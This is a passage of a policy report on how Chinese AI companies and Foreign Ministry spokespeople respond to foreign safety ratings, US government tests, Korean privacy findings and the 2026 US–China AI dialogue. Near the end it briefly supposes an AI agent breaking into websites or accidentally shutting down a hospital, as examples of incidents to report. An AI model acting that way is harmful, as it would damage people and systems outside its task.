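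Chinese regulators take even formally voluntary standards seriously, and the Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that local authorities can withdraw subsidies, tax benefits, or vouchers for computing power. A developer that ignored these standards would risk far more than one that did not answer an American survey.

When China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, DeepSeek said it had added labels to AI-generated content because of the rules. It also published a document that day on how its models work and how it trains them. Foreign readers benefited from the document, but DeepSeek released it as part of complying with Chinese law.

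The companies also work with the state in other ways. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the national standard, and Z.ai has said it will send future findings of software vulnerabilities to state databases.

Companies that cooperate with regulators do not always behave well. Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot, for example, was officially listed for collecting too much data. Most correspondence with regulators remains private, so outsiders know more about what the companies are required to do than about how they do it.

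Legal pressure also affects companies outside China, including the American developers that updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The difference in how DeepSeek treats Chinese regulators and the institute probably has as much to do with each body's power as with its nationality. DeepSeek changed its practices within weeks for South Korea's regulator, even though that regulator was foreign.

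### Whether foreign grades have changed anything

The survey has produced information about Z.ai that would otherwise be hard to find. American companies have also used it to disclose information, with Google DeepMind sharing its internal whistleblowing policy and Meta giving details of its own.

There is much less evidence that a grade has changed what a Chinese company does. Z.ai has appeared in all four editions and still has not published a framework. When asked about whistleblowing, it reported no changes since the previous year, which let it skip the remaining questions on the subject.

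A higher score does not by itself show that an assessor influenced a company. The Future of Life Institute's score for DeepSeek rose sharply in December 2025 but fell back in the institute's next assessment. Such a rapid fall would be surprising if the rise had come from a lasting response to criticism.

Convincing evidence of an assessor's influence would link a particular criticism to a particular change. The *Nature* review shows this link for disclosure, because the referees' requests and DeepSeek's replies are public. The Korean case shows it for practice, because the commission identified data transfers that DeepSeek then stopped. For the index, comparable evidence would be a company citing a poor grade as a reason for introducing outside testing, or internal records showing that the grade prompted the decision.

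The lack of such a statement does not show that the index has had no influence. A Chinese company might not want to tell customers or officials at home that it had changed its policy because an American group criticised it. Staff could also use a poor grade to argue for more testing without anyone outside the company knowing. But these possibilities are not evidence that the index works.

A new framework from Z.ai would be hard to attribute to any one cause. The company promised one at Seoul, the institute has asked for one, European law now requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks, and Chinese standards may soon cover similar topics. Thresholds and outside reviews modelled on the institute's indicators would suggest that the index had influenced the framework, while a structure based on the European code would suggest European influence.

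## How Chinese officials and state media respond

Foreign Ministry spokespeople have made most of the known official comments on foreign criticism of Chinese AI developers, usually when answering journalists at ministry briefings. State media then repeat the answers, sometimes with revealing omissions.

Chinese spokespeople tend to mix three positions. They may claim that a finding is wrong, which outsiders can check against the evidence. They may accuse the critic of political motives, which can be true even if the finding is accurate. Or they may argue that national regulators or the United Nations should judge AI, which does not settle whether the model is safe.

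### The restrictions on DeepSeek in early 2025

Several South Korean ministries blocked access to DeepSeek in early February 2025. Asked about this on 6 February, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the Chinese government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. According to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally*, he also objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicising economic and technological issues. He promised to defend Chinese companies, and Beijing Review ran Xinhua's report of his remarks under the headline *China to resolutely safeguard rights, interests of Chinese enterprises* (2025).

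Guo denied wrongdoing only by the government, not by DeepSeek. South Korea's privacy commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' text to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent, which can be true even if no Chinese official ever asked for the data. Guo also ruled out only illegal collection, so his denial doesn't cover requests that Chinese law allows.

The charge of politicisation fits some of the restrictions better than others. Global Times listed Italy with Australia, India, Japan and the United States as countries that had banned DeepSeek, and CGTN's headline, *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025), was similarly broad. But Italy's order came from a data protection authority and concerned privacy law.

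On 10 February a journalist asked Guo about DeepSeek more generally. "We take the safety and security of AI seriously," he replied, according to CGTN's *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025). He also said that China opposed drawing ideological lines. He was stating principles, not describing how anyone had tested DeepSeek's models.

In March another spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave almost the same answer twice. On 10 March she responded to news that the Trump administration might ban DeepSeek from government devices (Mo, 2025, *China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban*). Eight days later she was asked about reports that US Commerce Department bureaus had told their staff of such a ban (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). Both times she objected to stretching the concept of national security and promised to protect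 Chinese companies. She had few findings to refute, because a government can ban an app from its own devices as a precaution without testing it.

### Tests and allegations by the US government

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek gave Chinese officials much more to dispute because it reported figures for named models. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", which gave them an obvious reason to complain about political motives. Even so, no official Chinese reply seems to have appeared in English, though an embassy or a Chinese-language outlet may have published one.

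The timing could explain part of the silence. CAISI published the evaluation on 30 September, the day before China's National Day holiday, during which the ministry normally suspends its briefings. By the time the briefings resumed, journalists may have had other questions.

The ministry did respond a year later, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Agence France-Presse asked Mao about the accusation on 9 September 2026. She said she had not read the reports, but that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation.

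Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) and *美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企，外交部回应* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper, both included Mao's admission that she had not read the reports. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) omitted this and reported her hope that Washington would stop making "groundless accusations to smear China".

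Mao's response is the clearest case of a Chinese official calling a foreign finding about these companies wrong, but she had not read the report and offered no evidence against it. The accusation concerned copying, not safety, so her answer is only a rough guide to how the ministry would treat a poor safety result.

### Criticism from companies and nonprofits

None of these replies mentions the AI Safety Index, and it is unclear whether any Chinese official has commented on it. The closest comparison is the ministry's response to American technology executives.

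In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and described China's AI progress as a threat to US national security. Guo replied on 14 September that spreading threat narratives, provoking confrontation and "engaging in malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Guo could present the warning as self-serving. That argument would be harder to use against the Future of Life Institute, which sells no models, though he could still call it an American campaign group.

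Guo was milder the next day, when a journalist asked about the same calls and how China assesses AI's risks. He said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", and pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which had come out the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quoted him as saying that China took AI's inherent risks seriously.

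Guo's answer overlaps with the concerns behind the index's Existential Safety domain, but an official can share the institute's worry about losing control of AI without addressing the F it gave DeepSeek. A framework that recommends safeguards also doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba follows them.

The table compares the known replies with the two assessments that seem to have received none.

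| Date | What prompted the reply | Source of the criticism | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Blocks on DeepSeek | South Korean ministries | Denied ordering illegal data collection; alleged politicisation |
| 10 and 18 March 2025 | Bans on government devices, planned or in force | US government | Alleged politicisation |
| September 2025 | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | US government testers | No reply known |
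| 9 September 2026 | Accusations of distillation | US agencies | Called the accusations groundless |
| 14 September 2026 | Calls to slow AI and warnings about China | American executives | Objected to "threat narratives" |
| 15 September 2026 | Calls to slow AI | American executives | Cited Chinese rules and the role of the UN |
| December 2024 to July 2026 | Four editions of the AI Safety Index | US nonprofit | No reply known |

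Chinese officials seem to react to restrictions on Chinese companies and to claims that China is a threat, whether those claims come from a government or an executive. There is no known official reply to either the nonprofit's ratings or the US government test, so these cases don't show that officials treat a nonprofit more gently. The sample is small, and journalists influence it by choosing what to ask. A spokesperson also has little reason to bring up a bad grade that most people in China have never heard of.

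### National regulators or the United Nations

On 15 September Guo also said that no country or enterprise could develop effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. He repeated the point about the UN on 28 September when asked about talks with the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

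Lin Jian, another ministry spokesperson, has emphasized national authority more. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that he called on countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and opposed dividing them into camps over AI. He was responding to reports that Washington planned to press partners in an American AI initiative not to join conflicting schemes, so his remarks were about alliances rather than safety tests.

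None of the three spokespeople rejected all foreign assessment, though critics could read their remarks that way. If no country can solve the problem alone, then neither Chinese nor American regulators can. Guo also did not propose that the UN test models or inspect companies. The argument about authority is therefore a reason to distrust a system run by one country, but it provides no other way for the public to learn how DeepSeek manages risk.

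Officials have also promoted international bodies in which China has a leading role. In June 2026, Mao said China wanted an "open, equal, fair, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI and promoted its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026). China launched the organization in Shanghai on 16 July with 29 founding members. It has since grown to 37 members, mostly from the Global South, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. It could one day set rules for testing, but its stated purpose is inclusive governance, and membership alone would not give countries access to Chinese developers' records.

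### When the criticism comes from inside China

Chinese authorities criticise Chinese AI products in public. For example, they named Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot in an official listing that concerned personal data and consent, as did the South Korean finding against DeepSeek.

The Chinese state therefore accepts that a Chinese chatbot can mishandle data. In foreign cases, the Foreign Ministry seems to object more to who makes that judgement and what restrictions follow. This comparison is a little unfair to the ministry, because its job is to defend Chinese interests abroad, while the list protects users at home. Few foreign ministries would publicly side with another country's regulator against a domestic company.

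Officials are more guarded about misuse. The state institute CAICT anonymized most of its results on Chinese coding models, whereas CAISI named GLM-5.2 when it reported weak safeguards against exploit development. Chinese officials would have trouble dismissing that finding as a political invention, because CAICT had already found a similar weakness in models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. They could more easily object that CAISI's report singled out one company.

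Domestic warnings include only what the authorities choose to announce. The Qingyan listing, for example, did not cover how Z.ai decides whether a model is safe to release.

### Official channels that include foreigners

China does take part in international work on AI safety, though mostly in forums where experts compare research or governments exchange views.

Foreign officials can reach Chinese experts through the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues found that the association's main role is representation rather than testing, so it could more easily arrange a meeting about evaluation methods than an inspection of Alibaba.

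Chinese experts, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, also contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI and doesn't grade companies. Its foreign and Chinese contributors may agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and still not know whether DeepSeek has run such a test.

Joint testing by governments would come closer to assessing a developer. The obvious place for it would be the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China is not a member. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Under such an arrangement, foreign governments might accept a Chinese laboratory's test of a Qwen model. They would still rely on a Chinese assessor, though perhaps with agreed methods and more detail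 than they get now.

China's bilateral talks are at an early stage. The Standard reported that Australia and China agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI safety and governance, days after Australia signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains. Nothing reported about the dialogue suggests that Australian testers would get access to Chinese companies.

### The dialogue with the United States

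The most prominent channel, a dialogue between China and the US on AI, began in September 2026 as part of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the exchanges.

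Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump then agreed at the White House to continue. The two governments issued almost identical statements, which ChinaTechNews quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", for the dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called it the AI dialogue. On 28 September, Guo welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, as The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

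That tone is very different from the tone of his complaint about threat narratives two weeks earlier. The dialogue treats China as an equal, while Amodei's essay treated it as a danger. Officials may care about that difference as much as about the subject itself.

#### Where the talks stood by December 2026

Bessent gave the clearest sign that the talks might cover testing when he said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

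Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is hard for outsiders to hold either government to it.

United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place that day. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Practice ratings examine something close to this, but the proposal was a commentator's suggestion and not an agreed agenda.

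#### What the talks could reveal about a company

Neither part of the agreement lets American officials assess a Chinese developer. Each side could learn how the other tests models by exchanging best practices, without sharing results for any named company.

The incident channel could reveal more about a particular company, but only after an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down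 a hospital.

China already has part of what Triolo describes, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. If an Alibaba agent caused such an incident, the Chinese government could inform the U.S. government without telling the public, and the reviewers who grade Alibaba Cloud might never hear of it.

American testers would need a separate agreement to test a Chinese model before release or to see a company's internal records, and that agreement would be much harder to negotiate than an incident channel. Yeni Şafak paraphrased Guo as saying that the dialogue rests on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", so China would probably ask for similar access to OpenAI or Anthropic in return. The US government is unlikely to grant it soon. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access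 to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.
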